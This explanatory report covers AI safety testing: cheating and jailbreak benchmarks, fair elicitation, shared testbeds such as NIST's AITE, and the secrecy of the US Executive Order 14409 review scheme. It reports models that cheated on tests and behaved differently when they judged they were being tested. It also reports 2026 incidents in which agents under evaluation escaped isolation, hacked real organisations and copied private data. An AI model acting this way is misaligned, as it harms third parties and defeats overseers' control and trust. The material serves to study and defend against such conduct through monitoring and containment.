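| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences between scores in this table could be due to chance. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its score is not clearly better than Gemini 4 Neon's. But the gap between the top and bottom scores is far too large to be due to chance.

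The cheating rate also doesn't measure safety in general. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection. Two other benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. On the biological weapons benchmark, the rate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Both benchmarks test safeguards, so they don't measure how useful the help would have been. Coverage is also uneven, since Gray Swan lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon.

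An outside body such as Gray Swan can compare developers without asking them to agree on anything. The weak point is its funding. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal reports that it is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks.

### Identical scoring, different prompts

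A fair comparison requires scoring every model by the same rules. If an agent starts on a malicious task and then pauses to ask a question, the tester has to decide whether that is a pass and apply the same decision whoever made the model. In the Network's exercise, human markers failed such cases and some AI judges passed them. Testers also need a consistent rule for cheating of the kind that AISI found, because the results aren't comparable if they discard those runs for one model and count them as successes for another.

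UK AISI, describing the Network's work on comparability, separates how testers generate a model's outputs from how they analyse them. Using identical prompts to generate outputs can be unfair because models respond differently to wording, tools and settings. The table gives an invented example in which two models attempt the same hacking tasks.

| Method | Model P solves | Model Q solves |
|---|---|---|
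| The same prompt for both | 40% | 55% |
| The best of 20 prompts for each | 62% | 58% |

Q looks more dangerous with one prompt, but P looks more dangerous after equal effort on each model. A government that wants to know what an attacker could achieve should use the second row, since an attacker would try more than one prompt. The first row may be more relevant to a business that plans to switch models without rewriting its software.

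A setting with the same name can affect two models differently. In the hacking exercise, one model was less sensitive to temperature than the other. It also had other settings that limited how random its output could be, which the testers suspected was the reason. Using a temperature of 1.15 for both would have looked fair but put the more sensitive model at a disadvantage. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend first trying several settings on a handful of tasks and choosing the best for each model.

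That freedom can bias the results, possibly without the tester meaning it to, if one model's prompts get a week of work and another's get an hour. Testers should hold the effort constant instead of the wording, with the same number of hours and candidate prompts for each model, and take the final measurement on tasks that nobody used for tuning. They should also publish the results with a plain standard prompt. If the two sets of results differ widely, readers will know that the ranking depends on elicitation.

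The same principle applies to attacks. A fixed list of jailbreaks makes a model look more robust than it is if the jailbreaks were written for other models, as the Gray Swan competition showed. CAISI has built an automated system that searches for attacks on each model and measures how much searching it takes to find one that works, according to NIST's March slides. The successful attacks will differ between models, but the search method and the unit of measurement are the same. One method may still suit one model's weaknesses better than another's, so testers would do well to run at least two methods.

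### Secrets, rivals and moving targets

Trade secrets seriously hinder some kinds of coordination but barely affect others. Anyone with an account can run the same scenarios through four companies' public interfaces. Comparing their internal monitoring would require one tester to learn confidential details from all four, and each company would worry about what its rivals might learn. Warning another company about an attack falls between these cases, because the recipient needs to know the attack but not the sender's training methods or filter design.

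Competition law is a problem mainly when rivals make commercial decisions together. If four developers agreed to delay their next models until all had passed a test, a regulator might suspect them of limiting competition, however good their motives. Sharing information about an attack carries much less legal risk. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, though they were addressing conventional cybersecurity. Developers can lower the risk further if an outside body designs the test and each developer decides independently how to respond to the result.

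Developers also release models faster than joint exercises can test them. Gray Swan lists five new models from Google and OpenAI dated between November 10 and 18, 2026. The Network's third exercise took place in 2025, and its full report appeared the following January. Its organisers mainly wanted to study methods, which stay useful for longer than scores. Anyone who wants a current comparison needs a standing service that tests each version as it comes out. The exact version matters because models from the same company can behave very differently. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

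A well-known shared test gives developers a reason to train for it. Researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges. Keeping questions private is only a partial defence, because a developer may see them during the test. Testers should also replace some of the questions regularly. Gray Swan gets new attacks from public competitions. In the latest one, in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to break the models.

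### Several testers or one protocol

A single protocol would make results easier to compare and give developers one set of requirements to prepare for, but any mistake in it would affect everyone who used it. In the Network's exercise, a simulated version of the software site GitHub did not accept the search terms that work on the real site, so agents that used those terms failed. If every institute had adopted that tool, their results would have been consistent but wrong.

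If a tester has a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw, there is a 94% chance that at least one of three such testers working independently will find it. If all three run the same attacks in the same order, the chance stays close to 60%. Real testers fall between these extremes because they read the same papers and often use the same software.

Evaluators choose different things to measure, which is another reason to have more than one. On the day Gray Swan launched its tracker, Artificial Analysis published a safety index that instead measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Governments also have their own priorities. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part in the International Network partly to promote practices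 that "reflect American values". Other members may not want to choose which harms to test based on those values.

Adding testers helps little if they all depend on the same provider. For example, if three institutes grade transcripts from a fourth institute's computers, the group is closer to one independent tester than to four. Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators need control over their priorities, methods and publication, as well as resources that nobody can withdraw at will.

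The best compromise is the design the Network used for its hacking tests. Testers would agree on how to record the model version, the effort and the scoring, and would all run a small common set of tasks. If their scores on that set differed, they would know the cause was the testing rather than the model. Each tester would choose its own tasks and attacks outside the common set.

Repeating a test independently would take developers more time than running it once. They could limit the burden by reusing one trusted result for routine checks, such as whether an update has brought back an old weakness, and reserving independent repeats for results that determine whether a dangerous model goes on sale.

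## Shared and government-run testing environments

Testers who agree on a method still need somewhere to run the model. The Biden administration called such a place a "testbed" in its 2023 executive order, but people use that word for at least four kinds of environment. These differ in who controls the computers, who can see the test questions and what the model can access, so anyone writing guidance that recommends a testbed should specify which kind.

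### Four things called a testbed

The cheapest testing environments are free software that testers run on their own computers, such as Dioptra, which NIST released in 2024. A user picks an attack, such as altering images or tampering with training data, and Dioptra measures how much worse the model then performs. Inspect, which UK AISI released the same year, suits language models better. The tester specifies the tasks, the tools the model may use and a scoring rule, and Inspect runs the tasks and logs each step. If two teams get different scores, they can compare their logs to find out why. With either tool, a developer can still run a test twenty times and publish only the best result.

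A sequestered test makes that much harder. A host organisation keeps the questions secret, runs every model itself and reports the scores. The developer has to trust the host with its model, and everyone else has to trust that the questions are good.

Some tests need a secure government facility because the questions or the model's answers could help an attacker. An expert checking a model's advice on nuclear devices, for example, may have to compare it with classified information. The National Security Agency's classified benchmarks for frontier models also need such a facility. Only the few people who can enter these facilities can check the results.

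A simulated world gives an AI agent something to act on. The best-known type is the cyber range, which AISI's *Incident Report* describes as a controlled, simulated network that mimics real systems. The agent gets a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it alone over many steps. CAISI has built a simulated office. According to NIST, it copies Google's suite of workplace software and contains thousands of realistic files written by language models. CAISI uses it to test whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. Such hijacking is the main threat to the email assistant from earlier sections.

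One testbed can combine several of these. For example, a government could use Inspect to run a simulated network inside a secure facility and keep the tasks secret.

### How NIST's sequestered test works

NIST (2026) announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) on July 27, 2026. AITE is a sequestered test with two groups of participants, both of which must accept a participation agreement.

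Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task for models to perform on it. In return, they learn how well leading models handle their data, and they don't have to build a test themselves. According to NIST's road map for AITE (2026), in the early phases the agency will choose datasets that are easy to add and likely to be useful.

In NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, model providers submit models that work with the AITE API. NIST tests the models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, on data that the developers never see. *AITE* promises to protect the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive but unclassified government information.

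NIST scores all models on a given task with the same metric and posts the results on a public website, with a range of uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* says the agency posts results for every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it. A developer therefore can't hide a bad score once it has entered a model, but participation is voluntary, so it can choose not to enter.

The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The table combines their descriptions with the scores in NIST's *AITE Test Results*, which in mid-August 2026 listed a single "example model" that anyone can download. Lower scores are better on all three.

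| Field | What the model receives | What it has to decide | Trials | Score (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Part of an image showing how a tiny electronic device responds to changes in voltage | How likely the image is to show two quantum dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error of 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Genomics | An image of a small region of the genome and a list of genetic variants | Whether every variant on the list is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate of 0.56 (0.55–0.57) |
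| Public safety | Three frames from a video | Whether they show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost of 0.07 (0.03–0.10) |

The example model did worse than chance on the genomics task, where random guessing would give an average error rate of about 0.5. The public safety result is much less precise. The top of its range is more than three times the bottom, so another model would need a very different score to show that it was better or worse.

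AITE is a useful template for a red-teaming testbed, but it isn't one yet, because nobody attacks the models and none of the tasks tests a safeguard. NIST also warns against assuming that a model will do as well on new data and tasks as it does on AITE's. NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields.

A red-teaming version could keep the two groups of participants. Researchers and companies would submit attack scenarios, such as 200 simulated mailboxes containing planted messages, instead of datasets. Developers would submit the whole email assistant, including its filters and tools. Fixed attacks understate the risk, so the host would also need adaptive attackers, such as CAISI's automated system. Human attackers could work from terminals inside the testbed. The public website would show how many attacks succeeded, but only the developer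 would receive the working attacks.

### What became of the federal plans

Proposals for a federal testbed predate ChatGPT. In *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, Huang (2022) proposed one for AI models that the US government buys to provide services to the public. She argued that the country had no uniform way to check whether such systems were secure and robust.

NIST listed three projects under the testing-environment task in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order: Dioptra, the ARIA programme and a public challenge on generative AI. All three help people test AI, but none gives outside red teams an environment for attacking frontier models.

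In July 2024, the White House reported that the Energy Department, one of NIST's two partners in the task, had expanded its testbeds and was using them to study risks to infrastructure, energy and national security. The National Science Foundation, the other partner, had started awarding planning grants to help researchers outside government design their own testbeds. President Trump revoked the order six months later.

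The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 revived the idea with a different aim, recommending that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation invest in testbeds where researchers could try out AI systems in secure, real-world settings and bring them to market. Its examples included agriculture, transport and health care. The plan also proposed a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems at the Department of Defense. Trials on a working farm might well reveal that a harvesting robot fails in heavy rain, but not whether a hostile competitor could take control of it.

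When NIST reported on its part of the plan in March 2026, it listed work on evaluations, standards and data centre security but no testbeds of this kind. This omission is only weak evidence that the idea has stalled, because the plan gave the testbeds to other agencies. AITE followed four months later, and NIST did not present it as a product of either the order or the plan.

The government has instead built its capacity to test frontier models mostly out of public view, through CAISI's agreements with developers and the TRAINS Taskforce. This helps national security more than it helps universities and small companies that want to test a model but have nowhere to do it.

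### When models under test reached real systems

A testbed for AI agents also has to contain them. In 2026, several failed to do so during cybersecurity tests.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July models in its internal evaluations got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities.

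The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during these runs. An outside partner had built the test environment, which had live internet access because of a misunderstanding, although Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that it didn't. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in tests built by the same partner.

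UK AISI had a similar incident in the same month, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of discovering the problem and found no evidence of real-world harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta's models had also hacked real systems during testing.

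Better isolation would have helped in each case, but the causes differed. OpenAI's models got past the company's isolation controls, Anthropic and its partner didn't notice that theirs were missing, and UK AISI had decided not to use any. That decision had seemed reasonable for earlier models, but the institute admits it didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved.

All three organisations have since tightened their network controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, these organisations must run hacking tests without internet access and confirm that access is off before each evaluation. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. OpenAI is adding further barriers so that breaking into one system is not enough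 to reach the internet.

Anthropic also wants testers to red-team the test environment before an evaluation by having the model look for weaknesses in it and then try to escape. This should happen under close human supervision and ideally inside a second closed environment, and the model should be told to stop and report if it succeeds. The precaution is sensible because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and the model needs to escape in only one of them.

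Live monitoring is another major change. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's new monitor can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person.

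Testers are also checking that their tasks have a solution. The hacking test involved in the OpenAI incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Much of the agents' unauthorised activity occurred on those 198 tasks. UK AISI found that a mistake in some of its instructions had led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed, so fixing the tasks would not have prevented every violation.

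Anthropic now advises testers to tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has made a mistake with the network. If a claim about the environment is false, the model may mistake real systems for part of the simulation, as some Claude models did.

Anthropic found more problems in the autumn. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious model actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company said the known cases had minimal impact and that it had briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal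 evaluations, as Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports.

### Design trade-offs

Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less realistic. A real attacker can look up documentation, download tools and search for a target's employees, so a model tested without internet access may seem less dangerous than it is.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and a false one pushed performance in opposite directions. Designers should therefore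 worry less about hiding that an agent is being tested and more about details that suggest what the test measures.

It is often hard to tell how much evaluation awareness matters for a particular model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let this influence a choice, in 43% of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's automated audits, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic published little about whether this made the newer model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct for it.

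Realism also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test. A test without that software is a better guide to what a model might do inside a laboratory than to what customers will encounter.

A testbed can offer copies of websites and software libraries instead of the live internet. The copies have to work properly, which the simulated GitHub in the International Network's hacking exercise did not. Copies should still be the default for any model that might be able to attack real systems. Testers should use live access only when they can't answer the question with a copy. They should limit that access to named sites and have someone watching who can stop the run.

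Copies also make a test easier to repeat, because a real website may change between Monday's run and Tuesday's.

Keeping questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. If experts have mislabelled 5% of the images in a hidden test, a perfect model will score 95%, and its developer may spend months trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist. NIST publishes AITE's test plans, metrics and number of trials, which lets outsiders check the method but not the questions. A host could also publish a few sample questions, let outside experts inspect the rest in confidence, and release questions once it stops using them.

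Adding new scenarios keeps a test useful but makes its results harder to compare over time. A testbed might hold 500 attack scenarios and replace the oldest 100 every three months. An unchanged model might then resist 90% of the attacks in the spring but only 84% in the summer. The host can look for the reason in the 400 scenarios that both versions share. If the model still resists 360 of those, it resisted only 60 of the 100 new ones, so its score fell because the new scenarios are harder. After a year, only 100 of the original scenarios would remain, and the host would have to make long-term comparisons by linking each version to the next.

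Developers can also learn about a hidden test from their scores. A company that submits 30 slightly different models and releases the one with the best score has partly tailored that model to the test without seeing the questions. A host should therefore limit how often each developer can submit a model, and publish the number of attempts.

The last trade-off is between protecting the developer's weights and protecting the host's test questions. Something like the secure enclaves described earlier would avoid it. A developer risks little by submitting a model that anyone can already download, but the models that most need testing are unreleased.

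The model itself can also put secrets at risk. During the OpenAI incident, agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Anthropic now tells testers to keep the access keys for its models outside the test environment so that an agent under test can't use them.

### Who should own and run a testbed

Governments, AI companies and independent organisations can all run testbeds. The table compares them on cost, expertise, trust and conflicts of interest.

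| Owner | Cost | Expertise | Trust | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Taxpayers pay, which can open the testbed to small companies and universities | Has classified knowledge, but competes with AI companies for staff | Doesn't need to please customers, but may keep results secret | May want to promote its own country's companies |
| AI company | The company pays and already has the computers | Knows its model best and can test it during training | Outsiders can check little without special access | Makes money from the model it is testing |
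| Independent organisation | Needs grants, donations or fees | Can compare many companies' models | Can be high if it publishes its methods and funding | May depend on developers for fees or access |

Governments can have a stake in the results of the tests they run. In March 2026, NIST listed supporting the adoption of US AI, at home and abroad, among CAISI's areas of focus. CAISI also tests American and Chinese models, and reported that the Chinese ones were much easier to hijack. This finding may well be true, but an organisation that promotes one side should let someone else repeat the comparison.

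Government ownership has clear advantages for the most dangerous tests. A private company can't easily assemble experts on nuclear weapons or check answers against classified files. Developers also trust some government testers enough to let them switch off a model's filters, as they did for UK AISI. The institute's incident shows that a public body can make serious mistakes with that freedom. UK AISI disclosed the incident a week after discovering it, said which of its own decisions had contributed, and announced plans for a review by METR.

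AI companies have to run some tests themselves because only they have the model during training. They also have commercial reasons to continue when a test produces a strange result. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand its significance, and the company resumed its hacking tests. OpenAI later paused part of its training at considerable cost, so companies do sometimes stop despite commercial pressure. Still, an outside observer with access to the same logs might have raised the alarm earlier.

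Bringing in an independent organisation creates its own risks. Anthropic's partner built the faulty environment and Anthropic supplied the instructions, but neither checked the internet connection, and each could assume that the other had. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

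Evaluators' financial dependence on developers is harder to fix. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, which also published Huang's proposal, published one for a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators and assign them to audits, so that developers could no longer choose a lenient auditor. The clearinghouse would need funding that neither developers nor politicians could easily cut off.

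The best arrangement would divide testing among governments, developers and an independent host. Governments would own the facilities for classified and weapons-related tests, and developers would run early tests with outside observers present. The independent host would run the public comparisons with public money, using a sequestered design like AITE's. NIST could be that host if its testing staff had no part in promoting American products and outside experts could inspect its hidden tests.

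Dividing the work would cost more than giving it all to one organisation, and it could cause more misunderstandings like the one between Anthropic and its partner. Guidance can reduce the risk of misunderstandings by requiring every test agreement to name one organisation that checks the isolation before each evaluation and one person with the authority to stop the evaluation.

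## Classified testing under US Executive Order 14409

President Trump created the newest US testing scheme through Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, to deal with AI models that are unusually good at hacking. The order makes the tests classified, so outsiders can rarely check them. It doesn't require the terms for participating developers to be secret, but the White House has kept those private too.

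### What the order says

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the secretaries of the Treasury, War (also called Defense) and Homeland Security 60 days to complete two tasks. The War Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST, which led the work on red-teaming guidelines under the 2023 order, is now only one of the bodies the secretaries consult.

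The first task is to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmarking evaluates capabilities. The order doesn't mention red-teaming or call for tests of whether a model's safeguards work, and its threshold doesn't cover biological weapons or discrimination.

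The order's wording leaves some doubt about who sets the threshold and who decides which models meet it. After describing the threshold, the order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy at the White House) and several others. A law firm's alert, *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, and IAPS both take this to mean that the agencies set the threshold together and the NSA's director decides which models meet it. Others think the director does both. Under either reading, the NSA helps write the test and makes the final decision on the result.

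The second task is to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company finishing a model that seems very good at breaking into networks can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that the company and the government choose together to get the model ahead of the public. Early access is meant to help defenders such as water utilities find holes in their own software before criminals have the same tool.

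Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe the period instead as a review before public release.

The order also says that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked earlier draft that gave the government voluntary access up to 90 days before a wider release. Trump called off the signing after industry pushback, according to CIO Dive, and signed the new version two weeks later. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* includes the view that the shorter period was the only major change. Thirty days is enough for a serious test, but the order allows "up to" 30 days, so the government could get fewer. The Congressional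 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could be too short to identify some risks and the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official's explanation for not releasing it: just because something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft.

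Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day. Most of what is publicly known about its contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log who did. Officials from several agencies would take part.

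The officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. If the NSA finds a serious problem in week four, the developer will therefore have little time to fix it without delaying the launch.

The framework excludes models with downloadable weights. This could undo much of the defenders' head start, because an attacker who can download a model with similar hacking skills doesn't have to wait for a review. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies the framework might later include models with downloadable weights.

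The White House has given little public explanation for the secrecy. According to Mitchell, defenders of the decision cite national security and say the document is still evolving. The second reason is weak, because agencies routinely publish drafts and revise them, as NIST did with its guidance on misuse.

Accounts differ somewhat on who has seen the framework. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies at the August meeting. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says the briefings largely left out smaller and open-source developers. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework.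 It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders couldn't tell which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, who was taking part, and what legal authority the government was relying on. It sued on September 1. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group says it isn't seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It doesn't object to testing, and Allen (2026), writing on its behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says frontier models should undergo rigorous tests.

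The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September and that the government then declined to produce key documents. In an October 30 letter, the government said it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and was withholding all of them in full. The table is based on the summary of the government's index in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

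| Records | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, and privilege for internal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Privilege for internal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

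The national security exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified. But in August, the White House official defended withholding the framework by referring to unclassified material. A court could reasonably ask whether the government classified the framework later or the official was speaking loosely.

The claim of privilege is also open to challenge. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request for the framework and told Mitchell, "Final agency decisions like this are textbook public records". The government's best reply is probably that the framework is still changing and that disclosure would discourage frank advice to the president, but officials weakened that argument by showing the framework to the companies it covers.

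The government cited the draft order as its record on legal authority, which suggests that it found no separate document explaining which law permits the scheme. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions in the documents it reviewed for its November 6 report.

### What needs to be secret

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works," but accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark. The scheme has at least five parts that the government could publish or withhold separately.

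| Part | Best reason for secrecy | Best reason for disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Developers could train on them, and attackers could learn from them | Outsiders could find faulty tasks |
| Threshold | A developer could keep a model's score just below it | Developers could tell in advance whether a model is likely to qualify |
| Procedures | Details of how agencies store unreleased models could help thieves | Companies could decide whether to take part, and others could check that officials follow the rules |
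| Results | They could show attackers which models to steal and which systems to target | Customers and other testers could learn about dangerous capabilities |
| Criteria for partners | Applicants could tailor their claims to fit | Eligible organisations could apply, and favouritism would be easier to spot |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test items, because a realistic test might include a working attack on software that hospitals still use. Outside experts should still check the items for mistakes, as with any hidden test, but they would need security clearances.

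The threshold is the hardest to judge. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet it. Suppose a model is covered if it can break into 12 of 20 simulated company networks without help. If the NSA published the number and the networks, a developer could train its model to succeed in only 11. If it published nothing, a start-up couldn't tell whether to plan for a month's delay. The agency could instead publish a description, such as "can break into most well-defended company networks without human help", and keep the number and the networks secret. A developer could then run its own tests and make a reasonable guess about whether its model is covered.

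The case for keeping the procedures secret is weak. The government could redact details such as the location of its computers and still publish how a company applies, who reviews the model, how long each stage takes and how to dispute a decision. Protect Democracy argues that secrecy also impedes safety research. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and METR published detailed accounts within about six weeks. But researchers working on the problem still can't tell whether the government's review tests for it, or whether their solutions conflict with federal requirements.

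Test results become less sensitive with time. A report that an unreleased model can exploit an unfixed flaw in banking software should stay secret until the bank has fixed it. A year later, the same report might do little harm. In the meantime, the government could publish how many models it had reviewed, how many were covered and how long each review took. These figures would hardly help an attacker but would show whether the scheme routinely delayed releases.

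The government says it is withholding the emails about partners because it derived the partners from confidential customer lists that AI companies submitted. This is a fair reason to protect the names, as is the risk that hackers might attack a partner to get at an unreleased model. But neither concern justifies hiding the selection criteria. The use of customer lists also suggests that organisations that aren't already customers may have little chance of selection. That would be a problem for the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that the order is specifically meant to help.

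The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which an administration, using secret criteria, gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a decision without published criteria. Officials could publish the criteria and tell congressional committees in confidence who received early access.

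### Whether the scheme works as regulation

Critics from several political camps say the framework amounts to regulation. Protect Democracy calls it "a secret de facto regulatory regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described it as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Both the administration and the order describe the framework as voluntary.

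The critics' best evidence comes from before the framework was complete. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive. In response, Anthropic suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used that authority to control access to an AI model. The government first let only selected partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on June 30.

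OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 and said it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The earliest of the withheld emails is from June 25, the day before the limited release, which is consistent with this account. Officials were apparently clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework.

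These events show that the government could delay a leading developer's product without a licensing law, but not that it would punish a company for declining the August framework. There is no known case of such punishment. The export controls were a separate legal measure, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution, though Altman's words suggest it would have preferred a wider launch.

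The main legal argument against calling the scheme licensing, made in a Just Security essay, is that the order cites no statute that would support a permit system. The essay predicts that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose one. An essay on a Harvard Law Review blog also argues that export-control law is a strained fit for the June directive. But courts can help a company only if it sues. Anthropic had its models back in 18 days, which is faster than most lawsuits, so complying may be the better business decision even when the government's legal position is weak.

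The order gives companies that cooperate no firm protection, because it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer could complete the 30-day review and still receive an export-control directive the following week.

For the largest developers, then, "voluntary" is misleading, because refusing the review could hurt them, and they know it. But pressure on a few companies isn't enough for effective regulation, which also has to tell companies what to do. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, "knows what the requirements are to get licensed". The framework may since have answered that question for the companies that have read it. But according to Mitchell, some people in the industry felt officials had given little guidance on how the framework would work, while others said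 this was because it was still evolving.

Other companies still don't know the requirements. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry fears that firms outside the briefings won't volunteer because they know too little about the scheme. If that happens, the government will examine models from the companies it already works with and may miss a dangerous one from a newcomer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups behind the September letter, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that the rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know what's in it.

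Publishing the terms would fix the part of this problem that comes from not knowing them. It wouldn't make the scheme binding or give companies a way to appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This would give the government more formal power than it has now, but companies could challenge how it used that power.

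### Independent assessors and published criteria

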